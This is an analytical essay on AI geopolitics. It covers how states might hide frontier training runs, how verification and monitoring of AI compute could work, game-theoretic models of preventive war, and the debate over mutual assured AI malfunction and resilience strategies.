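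Building underground would hide a site from satellites, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. A site that normally takes two years would take six to ten, and competitors would be using much better chips by then. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), caution that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else. A rival could therefore notice the digging and have to guess its purpose.

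The need for power makes training runs harder to hide, but this obstacle shrinks each year. Scher and Thiergart note that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, a given amount of computing needs about a tenth of the power after five years.

A state could also spread a run over many small sites. Each site would be less conspicuous, but the project would need far more staff and equipment, and any technician could report it. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret under MIRI's proposed international treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 GPUs, and it would protect whistleblowers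 and allow inspections of suspicious sites. The conclusion is much less secure without those measures.

No one has published an estimate of the chance that a rival would detect a hidden training run. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's assumption that about 25% of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the figure describes smuggling rather than hidden training.

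The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also estimated a covert project's chances. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The group gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of victory in this scenario. Victory requires the project both to stay hidden and to progress fast enough, so its chance of staying hidden could be much higher than 10%. One reader objected that China could gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States.

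A secret run that produces the world's best model is getting harder to hide, because frontier runs have been growing and need ever larger sites. But better algorithms and chips reduce the resources needed to reach any fixed level of ability, so a model that would have required a giant data centre in one year might need only an inconspicuous building a few years later. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect hidden sites to become the first thing that a system of controls fails to catch.

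A government can be fairly confident today that no rival is secretly training a world-leading model by ordinary methods, but much less confident that no rival is training a smaller but still dangerous model or has found a method that doesn't require a giant site.

### How hidden arming can lead to war

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* why this kind of doubt can cause a war. In their model, one state can build up its military power, and a rival can attack before the build-up is complete. The rival receives an imperfect signal of what the first state is doing.

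If the rival could always see a build-up, there would be no war. The first state would know that a large build-up would bring an attack before the new weapons were ready, so it would not begin building. The rival would see that no build-up had begun and would not attack. This is essentially how mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) should work.

If a state's rival can miss a build-up, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late for the rival to respond. The rival knows this, so it cannot take a lack of evidence as proof of innocence, and it may attack without proof that the state is arming.

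A simplified version of the condition for attack uses three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the first state is secretly arming, *L* the rival's loss if the build-up succeeds, and *C* the cost to the rival of attacking, including any retaliation. If an attack would certainly stop the build-up, it pays when

*q* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*L*.

If a rival's secret arming would cause a loss ten times as large as the loss from attacking, an attack is worthwhile once the chance of secret arming exceeds 10%. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent domination would put the loss from secret arming very high, and could then justify an attack at a much lower probability.

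The model also implies that many attacks would hit innocent states. If the rival attacked whenever it was in doubt, nobody would arm secretly and there would be no reason to attack, but if it never attacked, secret arming would be safe. The first state therefore sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks. The rival is willing to do either only when the chance of secret arming exactly equals the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten attacks made without evidence would hit a state that was not arming. If the rival stood to lose half as much by attacking, the threshold would fall to 5% and 19 out of 20 would. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Their main illustration is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

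The model fits AI well in that a training run can finish within months, so a rival may have to decide before its spies have learned much. Its assumption that each state is a single calculating decision-maker that knows what is at stake fits less well, because private companies run most frontier projects and governments disagree widely about how much they would lose by coming second.

Even with openness, states would still have some reasons to fight. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Garfinkel and Skaperdas showing that states can go to war even when neither misunderstands the other, because an advantage won now also brings benefits later. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states do not know how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that a faster, more open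 race could be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. The model of Debs and Monteiro supports the case for openness, but it supports speed only if speed also shortens the period of uncertainty.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is hiding a dangerous training run, and considers an attack worthwhile if that chance is above 10%. It searches with satellites, spies and chip records, and finds nothing. Should it now feel safe?

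The answer depends on how many real runs such a search would find. Imagine 100 situations like this one. In 20 of them the rival is hiding a run, and in 80 it is not. If searches find 70% of real runs, they uncover 14 and miss 6. The government then finds nothing in 86 situations, and 6 of those, or 7%, involve a hidden run. That is below the threshold, so the government has no reason to attack.

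If searches find only 20% of hidden runs, they uncover 4 of the 20 and miss 16. The government then finds nothing in 96 of the 100 situations, and 16 of those involve a hidden run. The chance that the rival is hiding a run when a search finds nothing is therefore still about 17%, and attacking is still the government's better option, even though the rival is hiding nothing in 80 of those 96 situations.

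The table shows the chance that a hidden run exists after a search finds nothing, for two initial estimates of that chance. It assumes that searches never raise false alarms.

| Share of real runs that searches find | Starting suspicion of 20% | Starting suspicion of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 17% | 35% |
| 40% | 13% | 29% |
| 56% | 10% | 23% |
| 70% | 7% | 17% |
| 90% | 2% | 6% |

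If the government initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden training run, it must be able to detect about 56% of real runs before an empty search would remove the case for attack. If it initially thinks the chance is 40%, it must be able to detect about 83%.

Repeated searches help if they are independent. Four searches that each find 20% of real runs would together find about 59%. If all four found nothing, the chance that a hidden run exists would fall from 20% to 9%. Four sets of photographs of the same roof would help much less, because they are not independent.

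In this example, secrecy endangers a state that has no hidden training run. The state might keep foreigners out of its data centres to protect trade secrets or military networks, but this still makes its rival's searches less reliable, so finding nothing is weaker evidence that no hidden run exists. The state cannot easily correct its rival's mistake, because opening the sites it has would not prove that it has no others.

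Barnett and Scher identify a related difficulty with mutual threats of sabotage. Developers need security strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere with it. A company that tightened its security for good reasons could make its country's rivals more nervous.

The least reliable number in the example is the starting suspicion. Nobody has a record of past AI projects to calculate it from, so a real government would rely on its view of the rival's intentions. If the government put the chance at 5%, it would have no case for attack even without a search. If advisers disagreed about whether the chance was 5% or 40%, the quality of the search might matter less than which adviser the leader believed.

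### What an attacker could hit

An attack may fail to stop a hidden run, because a government can't bomb a site it can't find. The calculation so far has assumed that the attack would succeed. If it has a chance *s* of stopping the run, it is worthwhile when *q* × *s* × *L* > *C*. In the example with poor searches, where the remaining chance of a hidden run is 17%, the attack would need at least a 60% chance of success.

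An attacker that cannot find a hidden training run would have to attack something else. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists the possible targets of an attack on a country's AI development in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Besides data centres and laboratories, they include chip factories, power stations, transmission lines and the people involved, from researchers to investors. Attacking any of these might slow a hidden project that depends on them. A government could also attack targets that have nothing to do with AI, to force its rival to reveal the project or give it up.

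Suspicion about a hidden site can therefore endanger visible ones. An attacker might bomb a known data centre because the hidden project could be using it for part of its work, or could easily move there later. The attacker might also cut off electricity to a whole region because the hidden site is probably there, which would leave hospitals, homes and factories without power.

Attacks of this kind are less likely to stop the run and would give the victim more reason to retaliate, so they are less attractive than a precise strike on a known site. Concealment may therefore make an attack less likely overall but more destructive if it happens. This conclusion follows from the model, and there is no record of attacks on hidden AI projects to test it against. A frightened government might also overestimate its chance of success and attack when the model's condition for attacking was not met.

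### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller treats concealment as a defence. He describes three general ways to discourage a rival from attacking AI projects, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

Protection makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can hide its facilities, mislead the attacker about where they are, harden them, shoot down incoming missiles or keep spare capacity elsewhere. Its rival does not have to believe any threat or promise, because the defences are already in place. But the state has to pay for them in advance, and they may slow its own AI work. Partial protection may also achieve little, since an attacker can strike the weakest point. Mueller counts destroying the rival's means of attack as a form of protection, but warns that it could set off a major war.

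A state can instead threaten to retaliate. Mueller thinks this may deter a large missile attack on American or Chinese AI sites, because the attacker could not hide its identity and both countries have nuclear weapons. It is less likely to deter sabotage that is too small for anyone to expect a nuclear response, or covert sabotage by an attacker who hopes to remain unknown. Threatening only the attacker's AI industry would not be enough either, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange in which both sides lost their data centres.

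Reassurance influences a rival's choice between war and peace by making peace look better. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because its leaders thought their prospects without one were worse. China's leaders might feel the same if they expected to lose the race to AGI for good. The United States could offer joint research, share some technology, be more open about its aims or even deliberately leave its data centres exposed to attack. Mueller warns that a reputation changes slowly, and that rewards work best when they depend on the other side's continued good behaviour.

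These approaches can conflict. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability, and that sharing technology to calm a rival may also improve the rival's ability to attack. But he thinks most ways of protecting AI facilities are not very provocative, because they add little to a state's power to attack others.

That is a good argument for strong buildings and air defences, which a rival can see and which do not add to its uncertainty. It is a weaker argument for concealment. Hiding a run protects it from a rival that is already sure it exists and ready to strike, but if the rival is still unsure, concealment removes the evidence that might have prevented an attack. The state also has to keep the secret until the run is finished, since a rival that discovered a half-finished hidden run would probably assume the worst about its purpose.

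The danger is smaller if the rival has little interest in attacking. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them through espionage and put them to better use. Under that strategy, China would lose by destroying American data centres. It would still want to find hidden projects, but mainly to steal from them.

### Why openness is hard to agree on

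Rivals often don't want to reduce doubt, even if it makes attacks more likely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why. Two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but each will sign only if it can check that the other is complying. Inspectors who can confirm that a state has no forbidden weapons also learn where its permitted forces are and how strong they are, which its rival could use to attack.

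An agreement is possible only if monitoring can expose cheating without revealing enough to make an attack easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring often cannot do one without the other, so both states arm even though they would prefer not to. They find this problem in the monitoring of Iraq after the Gulf War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

A complete register of AI data centres would help a rival confirm that nobody was hiding a frontier training run, but it would also be a list of targets. An inspector who visited a site could learn how it gets its power, how its networks are connected and which parts would be hardest to replace.

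How much inspections would help an attacker depends on the kind of attack. The largest data centres are already on public maps, so inspections would add little to a rival's ability to hit them with missiles. They could help it much more to steal model weights or sabotage a run from inside. A state that relied on smaller, undeclared sites to survive a war would lose that protection as soon as it registered them. A state that relies on secrecy therefore has more to lose from openness than one whose projects are already easy to see, but it is also the state its rivals most want to inspect.

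### Inspections, overflights and automated checks

A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists many things that governments might want to check about each other's AI work, including the details of a training run, the results of safety tests, and the size and speed of a developer's computing resources. Checking computing resources across a whole country would do the most to rule out a hidden run.

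Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors checking an agreement three tasks: preventing the misuse of declared chips, making sure that every new chip goes to a declared site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think known methods could prevent misuse, because in the worst case inspectors can shut a declared site down. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, since very few companies make advanced chips, the memory they need and the machines that produce them. Finding undeclared chips is harder, and gets harder as dangerous training needs fewer of them. The eight proposals they compared still deal mostly with declared sites.

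Overflights would probably add little. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but the pictures still show only its exterior. A state can also close its airspace. The Open Skies Treaty gave its members the right to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left in 2020, Russia left in 2021, and China never joined.

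Power measurements can reveal more about a known site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes two successful methods that work close to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into the chips and identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases of disguised work.

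Few governments would let a rival attach instruments to their chips. A meter where the electricity enters the site would be much less intrusive, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds that training is harder to recognise there. The meter detects a repeating pattern in the power supply, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Monitoring a single data centre therefore involves the trade-off between accuracy and intrusiveness that Coe and Vaynman describe.

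Some proposals are meant to limit what a check reveals. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a rule under which developers would give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment, which is a kind of digital fingerprint, for each version of a model. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model's contents, but it would not match if the developer later presented a different model as the original. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using AI inspectors, which could examine the code and commands at a data centre and report to the other side only whether the site was following the rules.

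Both ideas could make inspections easier to accept, but both sides would have to trust the machine doing the checking. A government might reasonably worry that its rival had built an AI inspector to miss certain violations or to leak what it saw. Fingerprints and AI inspectors also work only at sites that inspectors know about, so they could clear those sites of suspicion but could not rule out a hidden data centre.

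Supporters of Plan A think the remaining gap is small. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, put the share of AI computing power in large data centres that owners could declare at about 99%. The initial equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap compared with a war. However, 1% of the roughly 20 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count is still about 200,000, enough for a substantial secret project if one state had collected them all.

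Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that any such system requires trust. Each state would have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the equipment and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. He also notes that the planners themselves say many of the systems they need do not yet exist.

Governments in late 2026 therefore have to rely mainly on methods that need no permission, such as satellite images, sales records and espionage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop more ways to monitor computing power on their own. This could reduce false suspicions if the agencies became much better at finding real sites, but a state that discovered the monitoring might hide its work more carefully.

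Time matters as well as accuracy, because an agreement is useful only if each side can react before a cheat gets ahead. Gan calculates this time for a hypothetical case in which two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips.

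In Gan's example, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

Gan's numbers depend on assumed payoffs and on a scenario in which AI progresses very quickly, so they are not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. They also count only the resources spent on monitoring. If the countries feared that inspections would help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman expect, the agreement could fail sooner. As catching up takes less time, a government that suspects cheating has less time to investigate before it must decide whether to attack.

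## The pressure to strike first

A government might attack a rival's data centres because it believes the rival is about to attack, or because it expects the rival to become too strong to resist. Strategists have studied the fear of imminent attack since the 1950s, when nuclear bombers were the main worry. For AI data centres, the fear of a rival's future strength is probably the greater danger.

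### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two sides that both want peace could end up fighting. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking this, so either might fire first in self-defence.

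In Schelling's "multiplier" effect, a small initial chance of attack grows because each side fears what the other side fears. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen without panic, between two rational players who understood their situation.

Warning systems can add to the pressure to strike first. Schelling points out in his 1960 book *The strategy of conflict* that such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will therefore accept more false alarms. Its rival then faces a higher risk of being attacked by mistake, and has good reason to become more easily alarmed too.

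Jason Ross Arnold describes a similar "preemptive spiral" for AI in AI Frontiers. Each government reasons that if it seems close to superintelligence, its rival will attack and win, so it should attack first, especially if it suspects that the rival is close too. Each also knows that the other can reason the same way. Arnold thinks disinformation could make this worse. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate how advanced its AI is, and a rival that noticed this would become more suspicious.

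### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much a government must fear being attacked before attacking looks sensible. In it, two governments each decide whether to strike the other's data centres or wait, without knowing what the other will do.

| What happens | Result for the government |
| --- | --- |
| Both wait | 0 |
| It strikes and the rival waits | −20 |
| Both strike | −40 |
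| It waits and the rival strikes | −60 |

Neither government can gain from a strike, because sanctions, retaliation and lost trade leave even a successful surprise attacker 20 worse off than it would be at peace. Both governments would wait if each were sure that the other would.

If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, the government's average result is −20 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* from striking and −60 × *p* from waiting. The two are equal when *p* is 50%. If the government puts the chance at 30%, it expects to lose 26 by striking and 18 by waiting, so it waits. At 70%, it expects to lose 34 by striking and 42 by waiting, so it strikes.

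The threshold depends heavily on how much a government would lose in a surprise attack. If it would lose 120 instead of 60, for example because all its best chips are in one place, striking first is the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds 20%. If backups elsewhere cut the loss to 45, the threshold rises to 80%. A government can therefore make itself less likely to start a war by protecting its own data centres, even if its opinion of the rival stays the same.

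The same numbers can produce Schelling's multiplier. Suppose neither government knows what kind of rival it faces, but both know the odds. There is a 25% chance that the rival will attack whatever happens, a 30% chance that it is fragile and would lose 120 in a surprise attack, and a 45% chance that it is sturdier and would lose 60.

A fragile state strikes if it thinks its chance of being attacked is above 20%. It already faces a 25% chance of meeting a determined attacker, so it strikes. That raises each government's chance of being attacked to 55%, which is above the sturdy state's threshold of 50%, so the sturdy state strikes too. The chance of being attacked has then risen from 25% to 100%.

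If the chance of a determined attacker were 15%, the fragile state would have no need to strike and the danger could stay at 15%. Backups would also stop the process if they reduced the fragile state's loss to 60, because it too would then wait until the danger exceeded 50%, and the initial 25% danger would not grow.

### What a first strike on data centres would gain

The nuclear analogy fits data centres badly in one important respect, because an attack on them leaves the victim's armed forces intact. A surprise nuclear attack might destroy the bombers and missiles the victim needed to hit back, so the side that went first could hope to save itself. A victim whose data centres are attacked can destroy the attacker's data centres the next day, or hit something else. The attacker can gain at most a better position in the AI race, and it keeps that only while its own data centres survive.

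In the game, a government that waits and is attacked loses about 40 instead of 60 if it can hit back in kind. That is roughly what it would have lost if both sides had struck at once. The threshold then rises to 100%, so a government gains nothing by striking first even if it is sure the rival will attack.

This weakens the step in Arnold's spiral where the state attacked first loses. That step is more convincing if one side is so close to a decisive lead that a few months' delay would make it lose the race, or if it relies on AI in the data centres under attack to defend itself. Secret access to a rival's computers creates a different pressure. The rival may find and close off that access at any time, so a government that depends on it has a reason to use it early.

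### The closing window

The stronger motive for attacking data centres is prevention. A state falling behind in AI may still be able to stop its rival this year, but not after the rival has used its lead to build better weapons and defences. Even a government that would much prefer to wait may feel that it must decide now whether to attack.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival's project will lead to permanent domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. An attack would bring a loss of 30 and, if made today, would certainly stop the project. The government could instead wait six months, and would then know whether the project was dangerous.

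If an attack would still be certain to work in six months, waiting is better, because the government would need to attack in only 40% of cases, for an average loss of 12 instead of 30. But suppose the rival is moving its work into better-protected sites, so that an attack in six months would succeed only half the time. In the dangerous cases, the government would then lose 30 from the attack itself and another 50 on average because the attack might fail. Over all cases, the average loss from waiting would be 32, slightly more than from attacking today, so the government attacks now, even though there is a 60% chance that the rival would never have dominated anyone.

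The rival could try to prevent this by promising not to abuse its lead, but it would have to keep that promise after others had lost the power to stop it. Even if its leaders were sincere, their successors might break the promise, and no court could enforce it against a state that had become stronger than all the others. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI-based weapons. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

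A promise matters less if the leader could not dominate its rival anyway. James Fearon argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not provide a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one, so even a much richer and better-armed country could not safely invade it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second in AI keeps its most important protection, its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a rival's imaginary superweapon could provoke an attack as easily as a real one.

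Strategists also disagree about how long the window would stay open. David Abecassis, a critic of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), thinks an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people, could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Mazarr doubts there would be a window. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, and he expects many of its benefits to take years to turn into factories or weapons.

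If Mazarr is right, no single month is the last chance to act, so a government can wait and keep watching. But if Abecassis is right, a government that takes the threat seriously would have to act before the recursion began, when the evidence would be weakest. A period of months or years would leave time for some investigation and talks, but also for organising an attack.

### Models of the race

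Two RAND studies use game theory to examine why states would race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a normal AGI programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The countries choose at the same time, they agree on all the benefits and drawbacks, and exactly one is certain to develop AGI first.

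The winner receives a benefit, *A*, and the other country receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. When either country accelerates, both also incur a loss, *c*, for dangers such as losing control of the AI or making it easier to build terrible weapons.

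A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from a better chance of winning, and the right side is the added danger. To use made-up values, if winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Choices | If the shared danger costs 10 | If the shared danger costs 25 |
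| --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With a shared danger of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they would have got 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a danger of 25, each country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and to accelerate otherwise. Restraint can then last if each side has good evidence that the other is holding back.

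Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then countries earn income from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because that income matters more. In the example with a danger of 10, careful development needs to bring in only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. So an agreement that works while AGI seems distant could fail as AGI gets closer, which is also when the pressure for a preventive attack would be greatest.

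The countries in this model can race but not attack. The model is still relevant to attacks, because the gap between winning and coming second, which makes the countries race, also gives the one that is losing a reason to stop the other from winning. A more doubtful assumption is that both countries see the same costs and benefits. If one government thinks AGI is very dangerous and the other thinks it is merely profitable, the first cannot count on shared fear to restrain the second.

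*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a game in which each can sabotage the other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the one-round version each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

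Repeated interaction can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it makes matters worse in Root's. Repeated games generally reward cooperation when a player that cheats can expect punishment later. That threat is weaker if one breakthrough or strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate. Both studies still find that a shared danger can give the two countries a reason to cooperate. Their results follow from assumptions, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a real attack is.

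### How likely is a preventive war?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) identifies four variables that affect whether a state attacks to prevent a shift in power, and applies them to AGI.

| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if | Pressure is lower if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected shift in power | AGI quickly brings a large and lasting military lead | AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces |
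| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival has many well-protected sites and spare capacity |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect heavy retaliation |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the stronger rival to attack or make extreme demands | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

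A government that expected AGI to transform the balance of power would still have little reason to attack if it thought the attack would fail or cause the very disaster it was meant to prevent. Burdette and Demelash worry about a government that both fears permanent subjection to a hostile power and believes it can use force without starting a general war.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They consider a preventive attack more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their study, reaches the same conclusions. These conclusions are expert judgement, because there have been no AGI races to calculate a rate from.

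A state that already has AGI plausibly has more reason to strike first than one that fears a rival's project, because it knows that the technology works and what it can do, while the other state has to guess. It may also have new weapons that make an attack easier. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although it knew what the bomb could do.

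If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country leading in AI is more likely to attack than a country that is behind. The usual discussion of mutual assured AI malfunction concentrates on the opposite case, and Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly imagine a state that is behind sabotaging the leader. The leader could bomb the data centres of a country that was catching up, and it might do so after the race appeared to be over. The country that was catching up would then have a reason to attack earlier or to hide its work.

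Leaders' beliefs about AI affect several of the variables at once. The study suggests that leaders who expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage are the most likely to attack. For this reason, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, treats it as an open question in *Import AI 430* whether leaders should be kept uninformed about powerful AI, although he writes that most people would call that crazy. MAIM has the same difficulty, because its threats can restrain a government only if that government takes superintelligence seriously, and doing so may also make it more willing to use force.

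According to Mazarr, neither government seemed to think this way when he wrote. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official opinion described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. This supports the low estimate for now, but Mazarr says a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change both countries' views.

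### Would the threat of attack restrain anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or is sabotaged. This objection is stronger if the sabotage might fail. If the programme is worth 100 and sabotage has a four in five chance of success, the state loses 100 by stopping and an average of 80 by carrying on, so it carries on.

The objection is strong against a demand to give up advanced AI altogether, but weaker against the narrower demand Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, which is to stay away from an intelligence recursion. If the state lost only 30 by giving up fully automated research, giving way would be much better than an 80% chance of losing everything. The state would still need to believe that its rival would not then demand more.

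Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far fewer strikes would be enough, because they believe frontier AI depends on a small number of enormous sites. The number of targets depends on whether an attacker wants to delay one training run or stop the other country from developing advanced AI at all.

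The most serious objection is that mutual threats would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid attention and neither knows when the critical moment has come. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the front-runners' models.

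A public threat to strike can add to the danger, even though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist anyway. In the worked game, each government bases its decision on how likely it thinks the other is to strike, and an announcement of readiness to strike raises that estimate. The doctrine would have to offset this added danger by slowing the race or by making it clearer what would bring an attack.

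### Vague red lines

Whether MAIM could make this clear depends on its red lines, the acts that a state says or implies it will answer with force. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one fairly specific red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague to shape expectations. But they don't think deterrence needs a precise, published threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

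They also compare red lines to laws that require people to behave "reasonably", which restrain behaviour without defining every case. Rivals could begin with an approximate line and clarify it through continuing talks.

Deterring attacks on power grids is a rather poor model for deterring automated AI research, because a grid attack is easier to recognise. A country knows if it has caused a blackout across half of the United States, and it had plenty of other reasons not to cause one. AI research becomes automated gradually. A company might have AI systems propose, run and assess nearly all of its experiments while a few employees approved the results. Its government could honestly say that people were still in charge, while a rival might see an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own. In a domestic dispute about what is reasonable, a judge decides before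 anyone enforces the law, but here the rival government would decide for itself whether the other country had crossed the line.

When a limit is vague, a cautious government stays well away from it, while an optimistic one takes another small step because nothing happened after the last. An ambiguous threat is therefore least effective against the government most likely to cause a crisis. However, a state that announces an exact limit encourages its rival to go right up to it.

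The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose also conflicts with the plans of private companies, since by their own account most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. A government that accepted the line would have to stop its own leading companies from carrying out those plans. If it did not accept the line, it might find out how serious its rival was about enforcing it only when the sabotage began.

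### Does protection provoke or calm?

A state that fears an attack can protect its data centres, but strategists disagree about how a rival would react. MAIM advises states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want the projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and would take it as ample evidence of hostile intentions if a state fortified its projects while refusing to negotiate or let anyone see them.

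RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend almost the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They take the idea from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

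Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", centres on resilience. He wants to protect AI facilities, strengthen the defences of infrastructure such as power grids, prepare to keep essential services running after an attack, improve intelligence on foreign AI projects, and invest enough to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it calls for both sides to remain easy to attack.

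Schelling made the related argument in *The strategy of conflict* that arms control could make both sides less safe if it left them with too few missiles. If each side had only a handful, an attacker could hope to destroy all of the other's at once, whereas a larger number would leave the victim enough to retaliate. Similarly, a country with forty data centres that could each take over some of another's work would have less to fear from a surprise attack, and less reason to strike first, than a country with two.

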